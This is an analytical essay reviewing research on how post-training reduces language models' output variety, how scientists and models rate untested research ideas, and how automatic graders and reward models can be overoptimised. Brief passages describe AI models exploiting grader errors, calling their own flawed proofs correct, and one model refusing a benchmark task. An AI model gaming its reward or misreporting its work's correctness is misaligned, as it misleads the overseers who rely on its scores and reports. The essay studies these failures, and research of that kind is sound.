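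When a model is trained on human ratings, the raters' taste can further reduce the variety of its answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and finds this typicality bias in existing preference data even when the answers are equally correct. More data won't remove the bias, because a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly will also predict their bias.

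A short calculation shows how strongly training can amplify such a bias. Let u(y) be the actual quality of an answer y, and let q(y) be its probability under the base model, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. Suppose raters' scores follow

r(y) = u(y) + α log q(y),

where α is the strength of their liking for typical text. If the base model is also the reference policy, ideal KL-penalised training makes each answer's probability proportional to q(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the score gives

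q(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

When two answers are equally good, training therefore raises the original ratio of their probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. If the base model gives one answer four times as often as the other, the trained model gives it 4⁶, or 4,096, times as often. Raters needn't be very biased to produce this result. The more typical answer scores only 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, points higher, so under the Bradley–Terry assumption raters choose it two times out of three.

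An unusual answer can still become as common as the typical one if it is good enough. The last two columns of the table give the share of comparisons in which raters judging quality alone would have to prefer it.

| How many times rarer the unusual answer is in the base model | Ratio after training if both are equally good (α = 0.5) | Wins needed to become equally common, no typicality bias | Wins needed, α = 0.5 |
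|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 to 1 | 53% | 70% |
| 10 | 1 million to 1 | 56% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁸ to 1 | 67% | 98% |

Without the bias, an answer that is 1,000 times rarer than another becomes equally likely if two in three unbiased raters prefer it, but with the bias, almost all of them would have to prefer it. This is a particularly damaging form of Silver and Sutton's mechanism, because raters err most on the answers that the model is least likely to try. The harm to new ideas depends on whether raters dislike unusual ideas or only unusual wording, which the probability of a whole answer doesn't distinguish. A new idea may lose little if it is written in ordinary prose.

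### Similar answers from different models

Using models from several companies may recover little of the lost variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked chatbots and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models produced two main groups of answers, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

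Randomly paired answers from the whole collection had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues warn that these pairs aren't a matched baseline. Comparing against them exaggerates the effect, since any two answers about time share a subject. Jiang and colleagues don't know why the models agree, but suggest shared data or training on text from other models. The main comparison doesn't include people's answers or test each model before and after post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from post-training.

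*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, October 2026) found more differences between models. The study collected 1.1 million poems by 16 models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. But Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26–53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. So models from different families may be repetitive in different ways, at least in their choice of words, and combining them could help more than the metaphors about time suggest.

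The poems also show that a model may be able to use a rare word or rhyme even if it seldom does. Each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs accounted for 31–50% of all uses. In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the figure was 12%. Some of that gap probably comes from the size of the collections, because a larger collection has more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more of the common ones. Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because the models seldom use most of their large vocabulary.

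Other abilities can disappear more completely. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to take one side in cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions when the prompt stated no preference. With more training, they failed more often to answer from the other side when instructed to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the other view; only a small share were outright refusals.

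The training was far more one-sided than a company's would be. Still, it shows that training can make a rare view hard to obtain even on request, which would matter to a researcher who wants a model to explore an unpopular line of thought. The models regained much of their ability to follow instructions when Dierking and colleagues trained them only to recognise which answer matched which view, though their default answers stayed mostly the same.

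### Remedies

The easiest remedies don't change the model. Sampling more randomly helps only a little. When Jiang and colleagues used a method designed for variety, with high randomness, 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Having the model reason in several languages seems more promising, since *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it raised the limit on how much variety repeated sampling can produce.

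Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, prompts the model to list several answers with a probability for each. It may work because a request for one shade of blue always has the same most typical answer, while even a typical list of shades has to contain several. The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original prompt with a plain request to list many answers. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers to each, the plain request reached 92% coverage with Llama 8B and 93% with GPT-4o, compared with 89% and 78% for the verbalized version.

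Changing the training has had larger effects. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, which trains one model to play several numbered roles. Six roles answer the same prompt, and each answer earns a reward based on how much it differs from the most similar of the other five. To avoid rewarding nonsense, MoDA gives this reward only if the answer's quality score passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Users who want a single answer leave out the role number.

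Qwen3-8B trained with MoDA reached a semantic diversity of 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best model trained with DivPO, an earlier method that favours rare, high-quality answers. Its average first-attempt score on seven general tests was 7.0 points higher than DivPO's and 10.3 points higher than the original model's. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, it named 40 different shades, while the original model named 18. Since both variety and accuracy rose, at least part of the usual loss of variety is a practical tradeoff that different training can avoid.

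But MoDA still relies on a reward model to measure quality. An idea that scores below the threshold gets no reward for being different, so the method can't help much with a valuable idea that the reward model badly undervalues. The threshold is fairly low because it starts from the worst of five answers by the original model, so mild undervaluation should do less harm than in ordinary RLHF.

### Whether less variety means fewer discoveries

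None of these studies counted discoveries. The closest measure in the Olmo 3 experiments is pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. The table lists it alongside the semantic diversity that the final models kept on each test. In CRUXEval, a model has to work out what a program will output, and in TruthfulQA, it answers questions about common misconceptions.

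| Test | Diversity kept (Think, Instruct) | Base, pass@16 | Think, pass@16 | Instruct, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 43%, 39% | 75.6 | 78.8 | 81.2 |
| Geometry | 62%, 51% | 50.3 | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 31%, 24% | 54.0 | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| CRUXEval | 38%, 26% | 61.0 | 65.5 | 76.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 21%, 33% | 28.5 | 19.3 | 19.6 |

Despite their loss of variety, the post-trained models solved more of the mathematics and programming problems than the base model, except for Instruct on MBPP. Some of the gain may come from overlap between their training data and the algebra, geometry and CRUXEval questions. The base model might also have caught up if given more than 16 attempts, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds to do so.

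TruthfulQA is the test most like a search for something that people have got wrong. The final models found a correct answer to about a third fewer of its questions than the base model did. When the popular answer is false, a model that concentrates on popular answers has fewer chances to give the true one. But all of the models did poorly, with about 10% correct at the first attempt, so this test is weak evidence.

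The Olmo 3 results allow a fairer comparison between two models with similar first-attempt accuracy but different variety. On the algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the final Think model, run without its written reasoning, both got about 49% right at the first attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Within 16 attempts, the RL-Zero model solved 79.2% of the problems and the Think model solved 68.2%. Variety seems to help when first-attempt accuracy is equal, although a model run without its usual reasoning is an odd choice for the comparison.

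Post-training also makes a model better at carrying out an idea, which can offset the loss of variety. Suppose an open problem needs an unusual approach that a base model tries once in 1,000 attempts and completes 1% of the time, so it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If post-training makes the approach ten times rarer but raises the completion rate to 50%, the model succeeds once in 20,000 attempts, which is five times as often. If the approach instead becomes 1,000 times rarer, with the same 50% completion rate, the model succeeds once in 2 million attempts. Whether narrowing reduces discoveries thus depends on how much rarer the useful ideas become, which an average over all answers doesn't measure.

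The models may also search within their reasoning, which these measures don't cover. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before comparing answers, and they leave the variety of that reasoning to future work. A model can try and reject many approaches in one long chain of thought, as OpenAI's model did before it disproved the unit distance conjecture. Quite different searches could therefore produce the 16 nearly identical final answers.

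## Scientists' ratings of research ideas and the results of trying them

A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, but testing an idea in medicine may take years and a large grant. Scientists therefore have to choose between ideas before anyone has tried them, and each choice is a prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense. The argument for a ceiling also holds only if experts underrate valuable new ideas more often than they overrate them. If both errors were equally common, averaging over many raters would cancel most of them, and a model trained on the average would lose little.

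### How reviewers scored novel grant proposals

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested for such a bias in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas on diseases of the endocrine (hormone) system and received 150 proposals of about six pages each. It recruited 142 of its own researchers as reviewers and gave each 15 proposals at random. The reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who wrote it or what other reviewers thought. The 12 proposals with the highest average scores won $2,500 each.

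A librarian assigned each proposal standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. Boudreau and colleagues then ranked the proposals by novelty, which they measured as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of the medical literature.

The most novel proposal had an expected score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, with a standard error of 0.64. This is a large effect, given that the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6. The estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 reviews, because the researchers had enough information about authors only for proposals from inside the university. Most of the effect comes from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

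Adding reviewers would not have solved the problem, because averaging reduces random error but not a penalty that most reviewers share. The random part of one reviewer's score had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which falls to about 0.45 when scores are averaged over 14 reviewers. The scores of the most novel proposals were also no more spread out than those of the others, though one would expect more spread if reviewers had merely been less sure about them.

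But nobody tracked what became of the proposals, and Boudreau and colleagues say they can't rule out that the most novel ones really were worse on average. The study shows that experts give very new ideas low scores, but the ceiling argument also requires that those scores be too low.

### Scientists' ratings of ideas related to their own papers

In a much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had scientists rate ideas written by language models. They contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background from each paper, and 26 models proposed hypotheses without seeing the paper's own. The researchers asked each scientist to rate five proposals for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true,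 and to rate their own willingness to adopt them. The 6,749 scientists who took part returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

Probability had the largest effect on scientists' willingness to adopt an idea. When a scientist rated one idea a point higher than another for probability, willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher on a nine-point scale. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13, and an extra point for novelty added 0.12. So these scientists preferred the more novel of two equally probable and feasible ideas, but it took about 2.6 extra points of novelty to offset one less point of probability.

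This caution may be sensible for a scientist who can try only a few ideas, but wrong for a machine that can try hundreds. Suppose a safe idea has a 50% chance of producing a result worth 1, and a risky idea has a 1% chance of producing a result worth 100. The risky idea is worth twice as much on average, but a scientist who can try only one will almost certainly end up with nothing. A system that can try 300 such ideas has a 95% chance of at least one success. Bao and colleagues found that probability counted for more in biology and medicine than in social science, and suggest this is because failed experiments in biology and medicine cost more. A model trained on these ratings would learn the same caution even if its own experiments were cheap.

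Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. They rated such ideas as more probable and feasible but less novel, and were more willing to adopt them even after Bao and colleagues controlled for those ratings. Some of this preference may come from knowledge rather than prejudice. The scientists had already finished their papers, so their data probably supported ideas close to their own hypotheses. That could explain the higher probability ratings, but it explains less well why similarity had a further effect on adoption.

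In apparent contrast, Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than the most distant reviewers did. The two results are compatible, because a specialist can be hard on other people's work in the same field and still favour a familiar hypothesis. Expertise seems to make people more critical in general, but more so of other people's ideas than of their own.

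Medical scientists were the most willing to adopt the models' ideas. Social scientists were the least willing, mainly because the senior ones were reluctant. In the survey as a whole, senior researchers rated the ideas' quality about the same as others did but were less willing to adopt them. Ideas in social science also got the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reproduce typical text has little settled knowledge to draw on in a field where researchers disagree about basic interpretations.

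The models also tended to give similar hypotheses for the same paper, though reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, covered a wider range than the others. Every model proposed fewer null hypotheses (that there is no effect or no relationship) than people did. Bao and colleagues attribute this to journals publishing few null results, so the models rarely see them.

### Scores before and after the experiments

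Two Stanford studies compare ratings of research ideas with the results of trying them. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, but only about 5% remained after near-duplicates were removed. The system then ranked the remaining ideas and submitted the best. A language model rewrote every human and AI idea in the same style to hide its source. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, and rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. They rated the AI ideas slightly lower for feasibility.

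These reviewers did not penalize ideas for seeming novel, and some evidence suggests they were more excited by ideas they found more novel. They may have meant something different by novelty than what the grant study measured by counting unfamiliar pairs of keywords, since an idea can seem new to a reader without departing much from the literature.

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones. Each researcher chose a topic and was then randomly assigned an idea. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

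| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by one to two points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas' scores did. The AI ideas ended up behind the human ideas, but the final differences are not statistically significant when each idea is counted once. The AI ideas therefore lost their lead after the experiments, but the results don't show that the human ideas were better.

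So the first reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, whereas Silver and Sutton's mechanism requires raters to underrate good ones. Overrating does a different harm, because a model trained on the first reviewers' scores would learn to write proposals that look exciting on paper, without any evidence in its training that they disappoint in practice.

The study also offers some evidence on whether reviewers underrate ideas. Funders rarely support proposals that reviewers dislike, so people rarely learn how those would have turned out. In this study, ideas were assigned at random, so those with low scores were tried too. Si and colleagues found that ideas' scores before and after being tried were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the excitement scores of AI-generated ideas, the correlation was moderately negative.

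A weak correlation means that many good ideas get low scores at first. If the two scores follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the chance that an idea in the top half afterwards was also in the top half beforehand is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

With ρ = 0.2, a funder who backed only the better-rated half of the ideas would fund 56% of those that later proved above average and miss 44%. A funder who chose half at random would miss 50%. However, scores from a handful of reviewers are noisy, both before and after the ideas are tried, and this noise weakens the correlation. The reviewers may therefore be better judges than the figures suggest.

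The later scores are also opinions, informed by experimental results whose importance reviewers can misjudge. The projects all concerned ways of prompting language models and had to be feasible within three months. Of 66 researchers who signed up, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the study provides little evidence about the quality of ideas from current models.

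*IdeaTaste* (2026) is more recent but did not test the ideas experimentally. It gave language-model agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with human papers published in the area in 2026. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap in expected success and the smallest in presentation. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. *IdeaTaste* interprets this as meaning that the agents had chosen weak directions rather than good ones the field had overlooked.

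We can't tell from the scores which of those two explanations is right. If experts undervalue what their field ignores, they will give low scores to the proposals that nobody in the field pursued. Before May 2026, experts would probably also have given a low score for expected success to a plan to disprove the unit distance conjecture.

### Models trained to predict scientists' judgments

Despite these errors, human judgment may be worth learning from. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings, starting from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. It learned to predict which of two ideas the same scientist had rated higher. On new pairs, the biology version was right 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The best existing general-purpose reward model got 49%, 53% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Leading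 language models, asked to rate the ideas directly, also agreed only weakly with the scientists.

Bao and colleagues compare these figures with a 61% rate of agreement between human reviewers, taken from 26,731 conference submissions. Their model's scores are higher, but the reviewers were judging finished papers rather than short hypotheses, and mostly on different subjects. The comparison suggests that the model agrees with scientists about as much as they agree with one another, but it doesn't show that the model judges ideas better than a scientist would.

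The model may have learned to recognize good ideas or to reproduce prejudices that scientists share. Its training can't separate the two, because its only target is scientists' ratings, and more ratings won't remove a bias that most scientists share. Researchers can distinguish them by carrying out ideas that the model scores high and low, as Si and colleagues did with human scores.

The model does let developers choose their own weights, because it predicts novelty, feasibility and probability separately and leaves out willingness to adopt. If their experiments are cheap, for example, they could give novelty three times the weight that the scientists gave it. This would remove some of the scientists' caution while keeping their knowledge of what is new or feasible. It would not remove any bias within the separate ratings, such as a tendency to overestimate the probability of familiar ideas.

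Models can also be trained on citations, which come later than a reviewer's first impression. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations to train one model to judge which research would have more impact, then used that model's judgments as the reward for a second model that proposes ideas. The first model also worked on papers from later years and on fields missing from its training data. Its advantage remained when the papers being compared were matched by author and institution, publication time and topic, so it had learned more than which laboratories are famous.

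Citations are still only partly a grounded reward. They reflect some of a work's consequences, because other researchers cite it after seeing it and often after trying to use it. But they also depend on fashion, and a rejected idea that nobody carried out has none. The second model's ideas scored higher for potential impact than those of other language models, but that score is also a prejudgement.

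Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, used journals' publication decisions instead. They asked models to sort management research pitches into four levels of quality. Eleven leading models averaged 31% accuracy, barely above chance, and models fine-tuned on publication decisions did better. So models can learn something about journals' standards from these decisions that they don't learn from general training. But the decisions came from editors and reviewers, who may resist unusual work.

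Other researchers assume that taste varies from person to person. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings, which preserves minority views that an average would hide. This could help researchers with good but unconventional taste, but it could equally give those with bad taste more of the bad ideas they favor.

For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, on which human researchers agree with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The test includes only judgments in which the researchers felt strongly confident. This makes the answers more reliable, but it probably also removes some proposals whose new ideas would divide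 opinion.

Replacing scientists with untrained language models might not reduce the bias. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that paper reviews by language models focus too much on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do.

### Choosing experiments when results come back

A bad initial judgment does less harm when a researcher can run a quick experiment and change course. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models do this on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The model can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI research. Every participant has the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill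 should matter little.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, to work under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments. They compared models with the best expert attempt at each problem. If that expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the efficiency of the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, while the experts cost $9,123.

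The interval is wide because results varied enormously between problems. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight, but excluding that problem from all the scores hardly changes its average. The trend is clearer than any single score. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

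This is strong evidence that a system that starts from human text can surpass experts at choosing experiments. It doesn't show that the system is better at judging untested ideas, since it can discard a bad idea as soon as the score comes back. To see how much the score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four problems. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though the experts had worked with the score. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant.

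The experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at interpreting results. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. The model rarely repeated experiments, so it was less able to tell progress from luck.

The research group Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it gave models tasks from its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standard for human work.

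Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82% by November, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. None of the six models in that round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

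In *TasteVal*, by contrast, recent models often kept improving their solutions until late in the run, probably because they got a score after each attempt. A model writing an article gets no score on its drafts, so it has to judge for itself whether the draft is good and which result matters most. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same distinction between tasks on which success is easy to verify and more open-ended research. Epoch's grades are also human judgments, but its staff gave them after seeing the finished work.

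### Whether language models can form new explanations

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argued in January 2026 that language models cannot form new explanatory hypotheses, a kind of reasoning philosophers call abduction. For example, astronomers in the nineteenth century found that Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit. Calculating the orbit from Newton's laws is deduction, and expecting the planet to keep straying is induction. Proposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it, which led to the discovery of Neptune, is abduction. If Zahavy is right, language models are limited in how they explore new ideas, and better ratings can't remove that limit.

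*TasteVal* doesn't clearly support him, because neither the models' solutions nor the experts' were found to contain a component that was new to the literature. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, and it found no new components in any of them. Most of the stronger solutions combined published methods. Among the experts' solutions, about 72% combined published methods, 20% only tuned a known one, and 8% modified one. A well-defined problem with forty hours of computing may not require invention, so the result doesn't show that people have an ability that models lack.

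A test that compared AI agents' work with a human invention gives Zahavy more support. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a new training technique that would match one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents clearly fell short, but the test covered only one invention, which was a method rather than an explanation.

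The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the question, because a proof can be new and difficult without explaining an observation. In the unit distance case, Sawin later supplied much of the explanation.

Bao and colleagues' survey is closer to what Zahavy has in mind, since its models had to propose answers to real scientific puzzles. The scientists who wrote the papers gave these hypotheses middling ratings for novelty and probability. This counts against the claim that models can't form new hypotheses at all, unless the scientists badly misjudged what was new in their own fields. The ratings don't show whether a model could introduce a concept that the literature lacks, as general relativity did. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so it is also unknown whether they were true.

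## Whether automatic graders can replace human raters

Scientists don't have time to test, or even read, everything that language models can now propose, so developers leave much of the judging to automatic graders. Some check a result against fixed rules or measurements. Others, called learned graders, are models trained to judge as a person would. People don't have to rate each result, but they still decide what the grader checks.

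### What each kind of grader checks

The table starts with the graders that depend least on opinion.

| Grader | What a pass shows | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what they intended, and whether it is worth proving |
| Software tests | The program gives the expected results in the cases tested | Which cases to test and what results to expect |
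| Simulation or physical measurement | The design did well under the simulated or measured conditions | What to measure, under which conditions, and how far to trust the simulator or instrument |
| Rubric applied by a model | A model judged that the work meets written criteria | The criteria, their weights, and the examples that train or test the model |
| Learned preference | A model predicts that raters would prefer the work | Whom to ask, and which answers to show them |

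A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, so the main risk is that the formal statement differs from the one people had in mind. If someone formalising the unit distance problem forgot to require that the n points be distinct, half the points could sit at one spot and the other half one unit away, which gives n²/4 pairs at unit distance. The checker would accept this as a disproof of Erdős's conjecture, though it has nothing to do with the real problem. The same risk applied to OpenAI's October results for as long as nobody had compared the formal statements with the original problems.

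A simulator or an instrument checks only the quantity it measures, so a program that searches for materials with high simulated tensile strength may well find one that rusts within a week.

Most of the work in research may come before there is an answer for a grader to check. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. They point out that physicists get to a calculation with a checkable answer only late in their work, after they have built a theory, asked a good question about it and found a way to calculate the answer. The best agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50. Yet in the researchers' experience, agents that have to come up with new problems focus too much on details that people would find uninteresting.

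### When right answers are rare

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is right, and a grader accepts every right proposal and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, it accepts all 100 right ones and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted proposals are right, even though the grader judges 99% of proposals correctly.

| Share of proposals that are right | Share of accepted proposals that are right, if the grader accepts 1% of wrong ones | The same, if it accepts 0.01% |
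|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

A grader that is good enough for exam questions can be nearly useless in a search for something new, because right answers are much rarer there. Requiring a second grader with the same 1% error rate to agree would cut false acceptances to 0.01%, but only if the two graders' mistakes were independent. Two models that learned from the same raters will probably accept many of the same wrong proposals.

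Even though only 9% of the proposals it accepts are right, the grader is a useful filter. A mathematician would have to read about 11 accepted proposals to find a right one, instead of 1,000. Using the grader as a reward for training is more dangerous. If accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected answers earn 0, then after ideal KL-penalised training with β at 0.1, the model gives an accepted answer 99.6% of the time but a right one only 9% of the time. This is because training multiplies the probabilities of right and wrong accepted answers by the same factor. Developers who looked only at the reward would think that the model had almost mastered the task.

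Results in real training can be worse than this, because the 1% error rate applies to the original model's mistakes. If the grader reliably accepts one kind of mistake, and that mistake is easier to learn than the task, the model will make it more and more often and the false acceptance rate will rise.

### Optimising too far against a learned grader

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how overoptimisation happens with learned preferences. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the larger one, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked the score the larger model gave it.

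The true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. One way to optimise is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gain in true score closely followed

d × (a − b × d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Choosing the best of n answers produces a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. So if the true score peaks when the grader picks from 10 answers, by the time it picks from about 740, the result is no better than an answer chosen at random.

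Random error in the grader explains part of this. If a score is the sum of true quality and equally variable noise, both normally distributed, half of any gain in the score is noise. Such noise slows the improvement but can't reverse it. But the true score fell, so something else must have contributed, perhaps kinds of answers that the smaller models consistently overrated. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and at a given distance from the original model it didn't measurably improve the true score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

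How much does it help to collect more comparisons? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the truth, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The gain in true score grew roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K),

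where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Once K exceeds about log M, optimising further brings no benefit and may do harm. When data is the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 22%.

The formula fits the experiments closely, but the theory behind it assumes the quality of each answer is independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise to new answers. Both studies also treated one model's scores as the truth, so their results don't account for raters' mistakes.

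### A grader trained to judge proofs

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1-Zero's training because they were hard to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company later trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The grader listed each proof's faults and then scored it, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

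The grader could earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it described faults that the proof didn't contain. Mathematicians therefore scored the grader's reports, and DeepSeek trained a second grader on those scores to check whether the faults were real. When DeepSeek made the second grader's assessment part of the reward, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's predicted scores stayed just as accurate. The quality figures also came from the second grader, so they are not independent evidence.

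DeepSeek then used the grader to train a model that writes proofs. About three-quarters of the reward came from the proof's score and the rest from how accurately the model assessed its own proof. Without training in self-assessment, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader could easily find errors. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, so the researchers needed new labels for the grader. To produce them, they ran the grader many times on each proof and used the second grader to confirm any errors it found. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels completely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

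The most convincing evidence comes from contests, where mathematicians marked the model's final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. So a learned grader can provide a useful reward where no exact verifier exists. Although this grader first learned from human marks, it helped train a model that outscored the best human contestant, which is possible because finding an error in a finished proof is usually easier than writing the proof. The mathematicians judged completed work, so their scores were not prejudgements.

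For the hardest problems, the system kept improving a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate checks. If a single check has a 20% chance of catching a particular error, the chance that all 64 miss it is less than one in a million. But if the grader never catches that kind of error, 64 checks are no better than one. Contest problems draw on well-known methods, so this weakness probably matters more for proofs that use unfamiliar methods.

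### Right answers that don't depend on the reasoning

DeepSeek's researchers built the proof grader partly because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied how rewarding only the final answer affects the reasoning before it. They applied RLVR to small models on 40 kinds of puzzles and measured two properties of the written reasoning.

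They tested whether the reasoning affected the answer by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and measuring how likely the model then was to give its original answer. If that answer was already nearly certain at the start, the reasoning had little influence. They tested whether a reader could check the reasoning by removing the answer from it and asking a second model to infer the answer, once with the question and once without. If the second model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning was sufficient by itself.

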